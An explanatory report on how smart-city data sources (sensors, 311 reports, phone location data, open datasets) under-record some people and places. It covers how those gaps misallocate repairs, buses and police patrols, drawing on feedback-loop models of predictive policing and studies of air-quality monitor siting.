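# Bias in Smart-City Data: Who Sensors, Phone Location Data and Open Datasets Miss, and How Services Are Misallocated

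## How city data are collected and where people drop out

A smart city runs its public services using digital data from sensors, residents' reports, phone locations and tables published by city agencies. Officials use these data to decide which streets to repair, where to run buses, and where to station ambulances and police. The data are biased when they systematically record some people and places more fully than others. A brief sensor failure does little lasting harm, but repeated gaps in the same neighborhoods can steer services away from them for years. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021) describes how this happens with residents' complaints. People report problems at different rates, so the city over- or underestimates how bad conditions are in each place and bases its response on those estimates.

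### The four sources

Fixed sensors are instruments that a city or its contractor mounts in one place, such as air-quality monitors, traffic counters, cameras and microphones that detect gunshots. Each record typically holds the device's ID, the time, and a reading such as a particle concentration or a number of cars. Agencies use the readings to issue pollution warnings, time traffic signals and dispatch police. The data depend on where the devices are installed, and some areas are sensor deserts, which no sensor in the network represents.

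Vehicle-mounted sensors avoid part of that problem. In Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighborhood, the company Cyvl drove every street with laser scanners and cameras to record pavement defects. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compared the results with residents' reports and found that only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports were within 50 meters of a detected defect, in part because residents report potholes and badly parked cars while the scanner mostly detects cracks.

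Residents' reports reach North American cities mainly through 311 systems, the non-emergency phone lines, websites and apps that people use to report a problem or request a service. Kontokosta and Hong count more than a hundred cities that run one. New York's received 36.5 million contacts in 2025, including 17 million calls and 16.4 million online visits (City of New York, *Mayor Mamdani Visits NYC311 Call Center to Thank Staff*, 2026). Far fewer become records in the public table, NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests from 2020 to Present*. It holds only requests that the city can direct to a specific agency, a little over 3 million a year. Tussey and Yan's *Principles for Open Data Curation* (2025) counts 41 columns for each request, including the type of complaint, the responsible agency, the address, and when the request opened and closed. Cities use the reports to send out crews and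 inspectors and to predict problems such as potholes, rodent infestations and heating failures.

One of the two kinds of phone location data is the call detail record, which a phone operator stores for billing each time a subscriber makes a call, sends a text or uses mobile data. Each record contains at least a code that stands in for the subscriber, the identifier of a cell tower and a timestamp, according to *Data Quality and Characteristics*, a handbook chapter from the United Nations committee of experts on big data (UN-CEBD). The record therefore gives the tower's location rather than the phone's. In the countryside one antenna can cover 100 square kilometers or more, as Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues (2023) note in *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science*, so a trip to the next village may not register as movement.

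App-based location data are GPS positions that smartphone apps collect from users who have given permission. Researchers mostly get them from commercial vendors; *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (Recalde, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) lists SafeGraph, Veraset and Cuebiq. In the Boston data used in *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each record gives latitude and longitude, a time, and the radius within which the device lies with 95 percent probability. These positions are much more precise than those from a mobile network operator, but they come from fewer people. A single operator may serve over half of all phone users, whereas the users of one app can be a small and probably wealthier group, according to UN-CEBD's *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative*.

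Governments have used phone data in several services. Between 2012 and 2015, the Estonian police planned how to distribute patrols using phone-based estimates of who was present in each of 237 municipalities and how this changed over the week and across seasons. Spain's transport ministry uses phone data to study travel demand, and the World Bank has used them to build tables of trips between districts for Bogotá, Buenos Aires and other Latin American cities. UN-CEBD's *Policy Applications for MPD* describes all three cases.

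Open datasets are tables that a government publishes for anyone to download. New York passed an Open Data Law in 2012, and its portal now offers about 2,700 datasets from 80 agencies. One row may be a restaurant inspection, a car crash or a 311 request. Planners, researchers and software developers use these tables, and New York's taxi regulator has used the 311 data when reallocating taxi routes. For most open datasets, an agency gathered the data for its own work and published a version later. The 311 table combines input from 16 agencies, some of which run their own software. It had more than 40 million rows when NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests Updates* (2025) announced its split into two files. Such a table keeps every gap in the systems that feed it, and publication can add more.

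### One person's path into the data

For example, a hospital cleaner might work nights, live at the edge of a city and use a prepaid phone. The city is considering an early bus and wants to use phone data to estimate how many people travel home at five in the morning.

The cleaner's trip enters the data only if the cleaner has a phone on a network whose operator shares its records. The share of a population that a source records is its coverage. *Biases in Human Mobility Data Impact Epidemic Modeling* (Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues, 2021) writes coverage for district i as c_i = U_i / P_i, users divided by residents. Coverage bias is a systematic difference in that share between groups or places. It varies by source as well as by place. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) found that in Mexico, location data from Facebook covered municipalities more evenly than a feed pooled from many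 apps.

Owning a phone doesn't guarantee that a person's travel is recorded, because a call detail record exists only if the phone does something billable. A cleaner who is saving credit may call once before a night shift and once after waking at noon, both times from home, leaving no record of the night's travel. A colleague who texts along the same route is recorded at a series of towers. Schlosser and colleagues named this difference in how much data each recorded person produces data-generation bias, which is separate from coverage, or whether a person appears in the data at all. Den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, study the same bias in app-based data and call it "data production bias". In app-based data, it arises instead when a user withdraws permission, tall buildings interfere with the signal, or the phone's operating system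 limits what apps may do in the background.

Even if the cleaner does use the phone at work, the data may still be discarded, because analysts usually drop people with too few data points to show a route. The strictest of three standards that Wu and colleagues applied in Boston required 300 points in a day, a presence in at least 40 of the 48 half-hours, and no gap longer than 40 minutes. About 1 percent of the days in the data passed. If a phone is switched off in a locker from midnight to six, it records nothing for twelve half-hours and the day fails. This filtering turns a data-generation gap into a coverage gap, because people who produced little data are then treated as absent.

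Phone data come without a home address, so analysts infer one from where the phone is used. Wu and colleagues take the most frequent location between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Flowminder's *Understanding CDR aggregates*, a guide from an organization that works with operators' data, takes the place where a subscriber's last phone use of the day most often occurs over four weeks. Either rule can place the home of a hospital cleaner who works nights at the hospital. The cleaner's 5 a.m. trip home to the suburbs then looks like a trip out by someone who lives near the hospital. Recalde and colleagues warn of this error for night-shift workers and for people with more than one residence. *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* (2024) found that well-established methods can give significantly different home locations, and *HoWDe* (2025) reports that its own method's accuracy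 differs between urban and suburban areas.

The last loss happens at publication, to protect privacy. Flowminder's tables omit any count of fewer than 15 subscribers. If 14 travel from the hospital district to the outlying one between five and six, the planner sees no figure for that hour. Smaller areas and shorter intervals push more counts below the threshold, so Flowminder advises using the coarsest resolution a task allows. That advice is hard for a bus planner to follow, because the planner needs figures for a single hour in a thinly populated district.

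A pothole on the cleaner's street goes through similar stages in a 311 system. Somebody has to notice it, care about it, have the means to report it, and trust that the city will act. Reporting also depends on what people expect. Kontokosta and Hong give the example of a tenant used to seeing rodents, who may complain less readily than one who has just seen the first. Reports that reach the city can still be dropped when the data are processed. Among New York's requests for 2022 and 2023, Tussey and Yan found 12,450 with a closing date earlier than the opening date, 95 percent of them from the Department of Transportation. An analyst who deleted these records would mostly be removing requests to the agency that repairs the streets.

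### The chain as a formula

The stages multiply:

expected records = true events × chance of capture × chance of surviving processing

Capture covers the first two stages, the device and the data it produces (or, for 311, noticing a problem and reporting it). Processing covers the other three, which are the filters, the assignment of a home area and the published table. The chance of passing each stage applies only to events that passed the earlier ones, so losses that look tolerable at each stage compound. If the chance is 90 percent at each of the five stages, 59 percent of events reach the table, and if it is 80 percent, 33 percent do.

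The benchmark problem is the difficulty of telling few problems from few reports. For example, two neighborhoods might each have 100 potholes. In the first, residents report 60 percent of them and 95 percent of the reports survive processing, which leaves 57 records. In the second, the figures are 30 and 80 percent, which leaves 24 records and makes its streets appear to be in better shape. The first neighborhood would also produce about 24 records if it had only 42 potholes. The city sees only the number of records, not the number of potholes, the reporting rate or the share of reports that survive processing.

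The formula applies when each event produces at most one record. Some events can produce several, as when three neighbors report the same pothole or a phone logs twenty points on one bus ride. For these events, the chance of capture is replaced by the average number of records per event, which can exceed one.

### Missing, misread and over-recorded people

Analysts often try to make up for people who leave no usable record by giving more weight to those who do, which works only to the extent that the two groups behave alike. According to the documentation of *Complete Trip* (2026), a dataset of journeys reconstructed from phone locations, weighting cannot fully compensate for people without smartphones, because they generate no observations.

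Misread people are in the data, but some of their details are wrong. A hospital cleaner whose workplace is recorded as their home is counted in the hospital district instead of the suburb where they live, so the citywide total stays correct. A check against the city's population would miss the error, and weighting could make it worse by scaling up the misplaced trips.

Phone data can count the same person more than once. One person may carry two SIM cards, and a single device may enter a pooled GPS dataset through two apps. A stationary phone can also appear to travel when it switches between neighboring towers. Some records do not represent a person. UN-CEBD's *Data Processing and Data Pipelines for MPD Initiatives* lists vehicle trackers and security systems among the devices that analysts need to filter out.

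Counting some people more than once can also hide the absence of others. If 50 of a district's 100 residents have no phone and the other 50 have two SIM cards each, an operator counts 100 subscribers. Measured coverage is then 1.0, although half the residents are missing from the data.

### Group labels from census areas

To determine whether a source under-records poor or Black residents, an analyst has to know who is poor or Black, but the records seldom include income or race. New York's public 311 table contains nothing that identifies the caller. The company that supplied den Nijs and colleagues with GPS data had no demographic information on its users. Analysts usually assign each person the demographic profile of the census area around their inferred home. Wu and colleagues, for instance, class a census block group (a small unit within a census tract) as majority Black if more than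 half its residents are Black.

Results of this kind describe areas, and reading them as facts about individuals is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Suppose a dataset records 60 people in a tract with 600 Black and 400 white residents. Coverage of the tract is 6 percent whether the dataset includes 36 Black and 24 white residents (6 percent of each group), 20 and 40, or 60 and none. If the people recorded in a poor tract tend to be its better-off residents, a comparison between tracts will understate the gap between poor and rich people. Errors in inferring where people live also affect the results, because someone placed in the wrong tract can be given the wrong demographic label.

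311 reports give the location of the problem, but the person reporting it may live elsewhere. This seems to be less of a concern in practice, since Kontokosta and Hong cite research from Boston in which more than 80 percent of registered users reported problems within 150 meters of home.

Labels for individuals are sometimes available. Surveys can ask people directly, and phone operators can sort customers by how much they spend on airtime. Operators did this for Schlosser and colleagues, who use spending as a stand-in for wealth. But people who spend more on airtime generally use their phones more, so this label is not independent of the amount of data it is supposed to explain.

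### Skewed data and unfair allocation

Data are skewed when they record some groups or places more fully than others. An allocation is unfair when people get less of a service than they are owed, so judging fairness requires a standard, such as equal service per resident or per pothole. If the city in the earlier example repairs every reported pothole, it treats all reports alike but fixes 57 of 100 potholes in one neighborhood and 24 of 100 in the other. By the per-pothole standard, the skewed data have made the allocation unfair.

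A gap in reporting doesn't affect who gets repairs if crews inspect every street on a fixed schedule. Services can also be unfair when the data are perfect. A transit agency with an exact count of every trip may still run buses only where they fill up, leaving a suburban cleaner without a bus to work at five in the morning.

Hamel and Holliday (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, found that rich, white neighborhoods on average get faster responses to 311 calls than poor, non-white ones, but also that poor, non-white neighborhoods tend to request services that take more time and resources. Slow service in poor neighborhoods is therefore weak evidence of skewed data, and may not be evidence of deliberate bias either. Whether a neighborhood is harmed by too few records or too many also depends on the service. With too few, it may miss out on road repairs, while too many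 may bring it more police patrols than its crime warrants, and those patrols then file more records, creating a feedback loop.

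## Formal models and simulations of services steered by incomplete records

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 faults, such as potholes and broken streetlights. Residents report 60 percent of the faults in A and 20 percent of those in B. If the city divides 40 repair crews in proportion to the reports, A gets 30 crews and B gets 10, even though both districts have the same need.

Missing reports alone do not cause this. If residents of both districts reported only 20 percent, the city would know about 40 faults out of 200 and badly underestimate its backlog, but it would still send 20 crews to each district. The split depends on the ratio between the two shares:

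crews to A / crews to B = (faults in A / faults in B) × (share reported in A / share reported in B)

A publicity campaign that raised reporting by half everywhere, to 90 and 30 percent, would leave the split at 3 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to phone coverage. If one district has a third of the coverage of the next, its residents will seem to make a third as many trips.

Sending crews in proportion to reports is a fairly mild rule. Many services instead start with the places that have the most records and stop when capacity runs out. If a city resurfaced streets only in the district with the most reports, district A would get all the work.

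### Why counts cannot separate faults from reporting

B's 20 records are an example of the benchmark problem. They could come from 100 faults, of which 20 percent were reported, or from 20 faults that were all reported. The first case calls for five times as many repairs.

Collecting the same kind of data for longer does not help, as Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove. In their model, faults appear at random at an average rate of Λ per day. Each stays open for a time T, which varies from fault to fault. While it is open, residents report it at random at a rate of λ per day, which is the reporting rate. A fault that stays open for t days gets λt reports on average, and the chance that it gets none is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the lengths of time that faults stay open gives the chance that a fault never enters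 the records. Distinct faults therefore enter them at the rate

Λ′ = Λ × (1 − average of e^(−λT))

With enough time, the city can measure Λ′ as precisely as it likes, but Λ′ is a single number that depends on three unknowns: how often faults occur, how readily residents report them, and how long the faults stay open.

The third unknown, how long faults stay open, is easy to overlook. If every fault stays open for ten days, residents report 60 percent of them at a reporting rate of about 0.092 per day. If volunteers then start clearing faults in A after five days, the share reported drops to 37 percent, although residents are as willing to report as before.

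Liu and colleagues also simulated the mistake over 300 days, using five types of incident that occurred between one and five times a day and all had a true reporting rate of 2 per day. An analyst who estimated the reporting rate from the number of reports per day would get 1.2 for the rarest type and 6.0 for the most common. This apparent fivefold difference in reporting comes entirely from how often the incidents occur. Studies that compare report counts between neighborhoods often avoid the problem by assuming that incidents are equally common everywhere. Liu and colleagues instead use duplicate reports of the same incident, which carry information that a simple count lacks.

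### Patrols that create their own records

Residents of B can report a pothole whether or not a crew has ever visited. Some police records, by contrast, come from what officers come across on patrol. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and departments send patrols there. If the patrols' findings go back into the software, they can create a feedback loop.

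In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) present a simple model of predictive policing with one officer and two regions. An urn holds one red ball for each recorded incident in region A and one black ball for each in region B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region, and puts the ball back. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that region's crime rate, and each discovery adds another ball of the same color. The other region's number of balls stays the same. The department wants each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

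If the two crime rates are equal, patrols should split evenly. In the model, the split instead settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every split, however lopsided, is equally likely. With more balls, the split tends to stay near where it began. If the urn starts with the 60 and 20 records from the opening example, and the officer is equally likely to find something in either district, A's long-run share of patrols will average 75 percent and will end up between 65 and 84 percent in about 19 of 20 runs. The officer's findings don't correct the initial skew, because the number of discoveries in each district is proportional to the visits it already gets.

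The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that even representative police data become unrepresentative once patrols follow forecasts based on them and find more crime where they go. The FAQs discuss a simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac.

The model's result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer finds an incident on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. A fair split, in proportion to these rates, would give B 52.4 percent. The advantage compounds because a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and each ball added for B makes another visit there more likely.

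However, the proof describes only the limit, which can be extremely far off. In this model, A's records grow roughly in proportion to B's records raised to the power 10/11. If each region starts with 100 records, A's share of patrols falls to a quarter only after B has accumulated almost 18 million, which no police department will see happen. The loop matters in practice only if the gap in crime rates is wider, discoveries are more frequent, or the software uses a shorter span of past records.

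Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They started the urn with 609 balls for the region with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the region with the second most, then added discoveries at estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Removing balls keeps the urn small, so each new record shifts the odds more, although they report similar results without removal. The busiest region should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but over 1,000 days the simulations converged on sending it all of them.

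### What residents' reports change

Most departments also record crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn every day and derive a formula for the long-run split. They conclude that reports weaken the loop without removing it, and the remaining error varies with the inputs. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, B's share in the 10-versus-11-percent case is 53.6 percent, about one point too high. For the two Oakland regions, the formula gives the busiest one 59.9 percent of patrols instead of 56.7, a modest error of 3.2 points that leaves it far from receiving every patrol.

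This reassuring result holds only if residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate. If the districts have equal crime but their residents report it in the proportions of the opening example, 60 to 20, the formula gives A 75 percent of patrols. This happens however much weight the department puts on what its officers find, because their discoveries repeat the skew in the reports.

### The proposed fix and its conditions

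The remedy is to discard discoveries in proportion to how often patrols visit. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department drops 90 percent of the incidents they find there and 10 percent of those they find in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the colors differ. The chance of adding a ball for A is then

(share of patrols in A) × (crime rate in A) × (share of patrols in B)

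For B, the patrol shares are the same and only the crime rate changes, so new balls arrive in proportion to crime. Survey statisticians use a related method, giving less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

Ensign and colleagues tested the fix on PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, by filtering its input without changing the software. They ran 300 one-year simulations. The forecasts fluctuated wildly without the filter and did not converge on the correct split. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. Some noise is unavoidable because the filter discards so many discoveries, 82 percent of them when the split is 90–10 and crime rates are equal.

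The fix also requires every region to have some chance of a visit. Software that always picks the 50 highest-ranked places gives the others no chance, and no weighting can recover incidents that nobody was there to record. The fix does not correct for incidents that residents fail to report, either. Suppose an officer finds every fault in the district they visit, and discoveries count as much as reports. Weighting the discoveries correctly would lower A's share in the opening example from 75 to 57 percent, which is still above half. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail if reports do not track true crime.

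The loop also assumes that visits produce records and do not reduce crime. Neither assumption always holds. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of forecast hot spots led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in the temporary hot spots. PredPol also said that it did not use data on arrests or drug offenses, which the Oakland simulations relied on.

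The urn model also naively treats a lack of discoveries as a lack of crime. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) model a police department that recognizes when its records may be incomplete. The officers in a district discover every crime there, up to a maximum of one per officer. If ten officers discover six crimes, the department knows there were exactly six, but if they discover ten, it knows only that there were at least ten.

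An algorithm that treats the capped counts as minimums provably escapes the loop, provided it knows the general shape of the distribution of daily crimes. The Poisson, a standard distribution for counts, fit Philadelphia's police records from 2006 to 2016 well, and the algorithm quickly found the best fair allocation. Without that knowledge, a method that guarantees fairness must at some point send a vast number of officers to each district in turn. Elzayn and colleagues define fairness as a crime having the same chance of discovery in every district, which can require a different split from the one Ensign and colleagues consider fair, where patrols are proportional to crime.

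### Unequal victim reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues asked whether leaving out arrests solves the problem. They simulated a system that learns only from victims' reports, so patrols add nothing to the data and create no feedback loop. Any skew must come from differences in reporting, as in the example of A and B.

The simulation used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime in the past half-year, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had reported it. The simulation generated 2,190 days of crimes that matched the survey's victimization rates, then deleted the share that victims in each district would not have reported. The forecasting model was like PredPol's, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted chance of another nearby. It was trained on 1,500 days and then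 chose the 50 square-kilometer cells it predicted would be most dangerous on each of 189 further days. The simulation repeated the whole process 50 times.

The model chose about the right number of cells in each district when it was trained on every crime, but training it on reported crimes shifted its choices toward districts where victims report more. Usaquén had the highest victimization and the lowest reporting rate, at 13 percent, and got only 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims report, got 126.1 percent. Kennedy's reporting rate is about twice Usaquén's, but it got six times as many hot spots relative to the correct number. The cutoff at 50 cells helps magnify the difference, because a cell ranked just below it gets nothing.

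The amount of crime it took for a cell to make the list also varied by district. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims report crimes, the least dangerous cells on the list had on average 2.7 times as much true crime as the least dangerous listed cells in Kennedy. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each cell, produced similar disparities, so they came mainly from the data.

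Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by the share of victims who report in that district. They used the exact shares, which no real department would have. The number of hot spots was then approximately right in most districts, but the hot spots were often in the wrong cells. The correction raises every cell in a district by the same factor, but some cells lose more reports than others by chance. Correcting for that would take a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas. Another problem is that existing surveys generally record where victims live, not where the crime took place.

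Another approach uses a neighborhood's characteristics to estimate what share of its crimes are reported. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, do this for census tracts using poverty, unemployment and six others. In Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, their forecasts were fairer between racial and ethnic groups but less accurate. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret because their data contain only recorded crimes, and a forecast that successfully added the unrecorded ones would fit those data worse.

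Such a correction also depends on whether the chosen characteristics predict reporting rates in the city concerned, and in Bogotá they might not. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, has the lowest reporting rate, but Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, is also below average at 17 percent. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple relationship between a district's wealth and whether it got too many or too few hot spots.

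More data of the same kind do not remove the bias. Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, ran a similar Bogotá simulation and tried to recover its settings from reported crimes alone. The background level of crime was set at 100, but they estimated 4.9 from two years of data and 4.5 from six. Part of that gap probably does not come from victims' failure to report crimes, because the simulation also deletes events to match the survey's victimization figures before it deletes unreported ones. They propose simulating the deletions as well, and adjusting the settings until the simulated reports resemble the observed ones.

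The Bogotá simulation does not include any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it. It is a best case for the software in one respect, because the model used to generate the crimes closely resembles the one used to forecast them. Real forecasts would have other errors in addition to those caused by missing reports.

### Predictive and traditional policing in Baltimore

A city that gives up forecasting software will often map recent crimes and concentrate patrols where they cluster. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares this traditional hot spots policing with the forecasting software PredPol. The study includes two versions of the traditional method, one using the past month of crimes and the other using about a year or more.

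The simulation used real crime records from Baltimore and covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, the method under test assigned officers to neighborhoods. One officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood, two had 75 percent, and three had 87.5 percent. Crimes that officers detected or residents reported joined the data for the next day's decision. Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, a reporting rate of 0 or 40 percent, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

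Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods in five settings, and the smallest gap in policing relative to crime in six. It also spread officers most evenly across individual neighborhoods in six. These results count against the idea that predictive software is necessarily less fair than the practice it replaces.

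The trends were less favorable to PredPol. Its distribution across neighborhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six settings, so a longer simulation might have changed the ranking. The racial gaps didn't grow steadily. Some shrank for a while as patrols moved from neighborhoods of one group toward those of the other.

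PredPol's simulated patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most settings when it included all crimes. The all-crimes result differs from Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If past policing skewed Baltimore's records, the simulation reproduces that skew, and a neighborhood whose crimes went unrecorded appears to need few patrols. They also apply the same 40 percent reporting rate to every neighborhood. As with A and B, equal reporting does not distort the split, so the study can reveal a feedback loop but not the harm that appeared in Bogotá. In the simulation, patrols do not deter crime, and officers are no more vigilant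 in places that the software has flagged. All eight settings use the same city and year, so seven wins out of eight are weaker evidence than seven wins in eight cities would be.

### Repairs, buses and ambulances

The arithmetic of unequal reporting and the benchmark problem apply to any service guided by records. The runaway loop applies less readily to repairs, because a visit in the urn model adds a record and leaves the problem in place, while a repair crew removes the problem.

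If each of the 40 crews in the opening example fixes one reported fault per round, they clear all 80 reports in two rounds, leaving 40 unreported faults in A and 80 in B. If residents then report the same shares of faults as before, the city receives 24 reports from A and 16 from B. The ratio of A's reports to B's has fallen from 3:1 to 3:2, and after one more round the city receives more reports from B than from A. Unrepaired faults keep generating reports, which draws crews toward the neglected district.

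Over time, a lower reporting rate leads to longer waits rather than fewer repairs. Suppose 100 new faults appear in each district every month, and each lasts until someone reports it. Residents report 60 percent of the open faults in A each month and 20 percent of those in B, and the city promptly fixes everything they report. Both districts will eventually get 100 repairs a month, so a count of completed repairs would show equal service. But A will have about 167 open faults at the start of each round of reporting, and B will have 500.

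Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, model New York's street tree inspections as queues that grow when residents file reports and shrink when inspectors visit. The parks department promises to respond to a report of illegal tree damage within 8 days. If residents take 3 days to report damage in one neighborhood and 12 in another, and the department responds on the eighth day after each report, the total waits are 11 and 20 days. They note that a city wanting to equalize total waits could add estimates of reporting delays to the model.

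Repairs can still create a loop. Crews may log other faults they notice on the way, which has the same effect as an officer's discoveries. A city may also base next year's budgets on the total number of past requests, so it keeps allocating money for faults it has already fixed. If people in B stop reporting because nobody comes, the correction described above never happens.

Bus planning is closer to the urn model when it relies on passenger counts. Carrying a passenger today doesn't remove the need for the same trip tomorrow, and more buses produce more boardings. A district without service records no boardings even if people there want to travel, which is an example of censored demand. Phone data avoid this loop because phones record trips by any means of transport, but they bring differences in coverage.

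Ambulance calls come from patients, and an ambulance stationed nearby does not create emergencies the way a patrol creates crime records. The main risk is therefore that people in some districts call less often when they need help. A feedback loop could develop if planners counted only completed trips, or if residents who had waited too long began driving to the hospital themselves.

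## Studies of where sensors are placed and who lives near them

A fixed sensor measures conditions at one spot, so where its owner installs it determines which people it leaves out. Researchers can study this without the sensor readings by mapping the sensors, deciding which residents each one represents, and comparing those residents with everyone else. Most of this work covers air-quality monitors in the United States, because the government publishes their locations.

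The main difficulty in these studies is deciding whom a sensor represents, because several reasonable methods can give different answers from the same map. Suppose a neighborhood is 3 kilometers from its county's only monitor. It counts as covered if the researcher treats the whole county as covered or draws a circle around the monitor with a radius of 4 kilometers, but not if the radius is 1 kilometer. The researcher can also record each neighborhood's distance from the monitor instead of classifying it as covered or uncovered.

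### Siting rules and their competing aims

US regulatory monitors measure six common types of pollutant, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. The finest particles, PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometers across. State and local agencies choose most of the sites under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, summarized in *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues, 2025). The number of monitors an area needs depends on its population and whether it has recently met the pollution limits. Agencies must cover several kinds of site, such as the place with the highest concentration and places with only background pollution. If an area has extra monitors, at least one must be in a community at high risk of poor air quality, for example near a port. Every state also needs one site for regional background pollution and one for pollution that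 drifts in from elsewhere, usually in sparsely populated areas.

The network's official purposes are to inform the public, enforce the limits and support health research. Haskell-Craig and colleagues point out that these purposes require monitors in different places. Enforcement needs monitors where the air is worst, while health research needs readings that match what most people breathe. An agency with several monitors can place some for each purpose, but the median metropolitan area has only one PM2.5 monitor, according to *U.S. Ambient Air Monitoring Network Has Inadequate Coverage under New PM2.5 Standard* (Wang, Marshall and Apte, 2024).

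Each monitor also has an official scale, the distance over which its readings should hold. A microscale site represents up to 100 meters, a neighborhood site 0.5 to 4 kilometers, and an urban site 4 to 50 kilometers. Federal regulations (eCFR) define "area-wide" monitors as those at neighborhood scale or larger, plus smaller-scale monitors typical of many similar spots in the same urban area. A monitor beside an unusual local pollution source may not qualify. Wang, Marshall and Apte note that the regulatory network focuses mainly on area-wide air quality and less on hotspots.

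### Two national studies

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Regulatory Air Quality Monitor Locations in the US*, Kelly, Cova and colleagues (2024) drew a circle around each of 7,771 monitors, using the longest distance its scale allows. They then counted how many circles contained the population center of each census block group. Their model compares this count with the number to expect if monitors followed population:

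expected monitors = (monitors in the country / residents of the country) × residents of the block group

It then estimates how the ratio of actual to expected monitors changes with the share of each racial and ethnic group.

Haskell-Craig and colleagues measured the distance from each census tract's population center to the nearest PM2.5 monitor. They analyzed urban and rural tracts separately.

| | Kelly and colleagues | Haskell-Craig and colleagues |
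|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 7,771, for six pollutants | 969, for PM2.5 only |
| Areas | 237,631 block groups in all states | 82,329 tracts, without Alaska and Hawaii |
| Measure | Number of monitors in range | Distance to the nearest monitor |
| Adjustments | Population, spatial pattern | Population density, estimated pollution, county and state, race or poverty |
| Main result | Slightly fewer monitors as minority shares rise | Mostly weak links with race; poorer tracts are nearer to monitors in cities and farther away in rural areas |

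The racial differences that Kelly and colleagues found are small. For particulate matter, the number of monitors fell by 4 percent each time the share of Native American residents rose by a factor of 2.7, for example from 1 to 2.7 percent, and the figure was the same for Pacific Islander and multiracial residents. If the pattern held at higher shares, a block group that was 50 percent Native American would have about 15 percent fewer monitors than one that was 1 percent. The largest drops for the same increase were 9 percent, for sulfur dioxide monitors in Native American and Pacific Islander areas. Asian areas had slightly more sulfur dioxide monitors than expected. The exact sizes are uncertain because some of the published estimates fall outside their own margins of error. For nitrogen dioxide, a 3 percent drop has an interval of 6 to 9 percent.

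Haskell-Craig and colleagues found that the average urban tract was 18.8 kilometers from a monitor and the average rural tract 51.9. Distance varied most clearly with poverty. For otherwise typical rural tracts, the model's estimated distance to the nearest monitor rises from 39 kilometers where 4 percent of residents are poor to 44 kilometers where 24 percent are. In cities, by contrast, a tract with 10 percentage points more poverty was about 8 percent closer to a monitor. Racial differences were smaller. An urban tract with 10 points more white residents was about 3 percent farther away, or roughly half a kilometer at the average distance. A rural tract with 10 points more Black residents was about 2.5 percent farther away.

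These national averages hide regional differences that partly cancel out. Urban tracts with more Black residents were closer to monitors in the Northwest but farther away in the Mountain region. Individual cities can differ just as sharply. Lexington, Kentucky, and Greensboro, North Carolina, each have about 300,000 people and one PM2.5 monitor, but Lexington's is in and near tracts with many Black residents, while Greensboro's is near tracts with few. In a segregated city with only one monitor, almost any site will be closer to some groups than others, so the location alone doesn't show whether officials considered race.

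### How adjustment reverses the racial pattern

Before adjustment, Kelly and colleagues' data show the opposite pattern. The median block group with a particulate monitor in range was 69 percent white, compared with 74 percent for those without one. For lead monitors, the figures were 39 and 72 percent. This is probably because cities have more monitors than rural areas and a smaller share of white residents.

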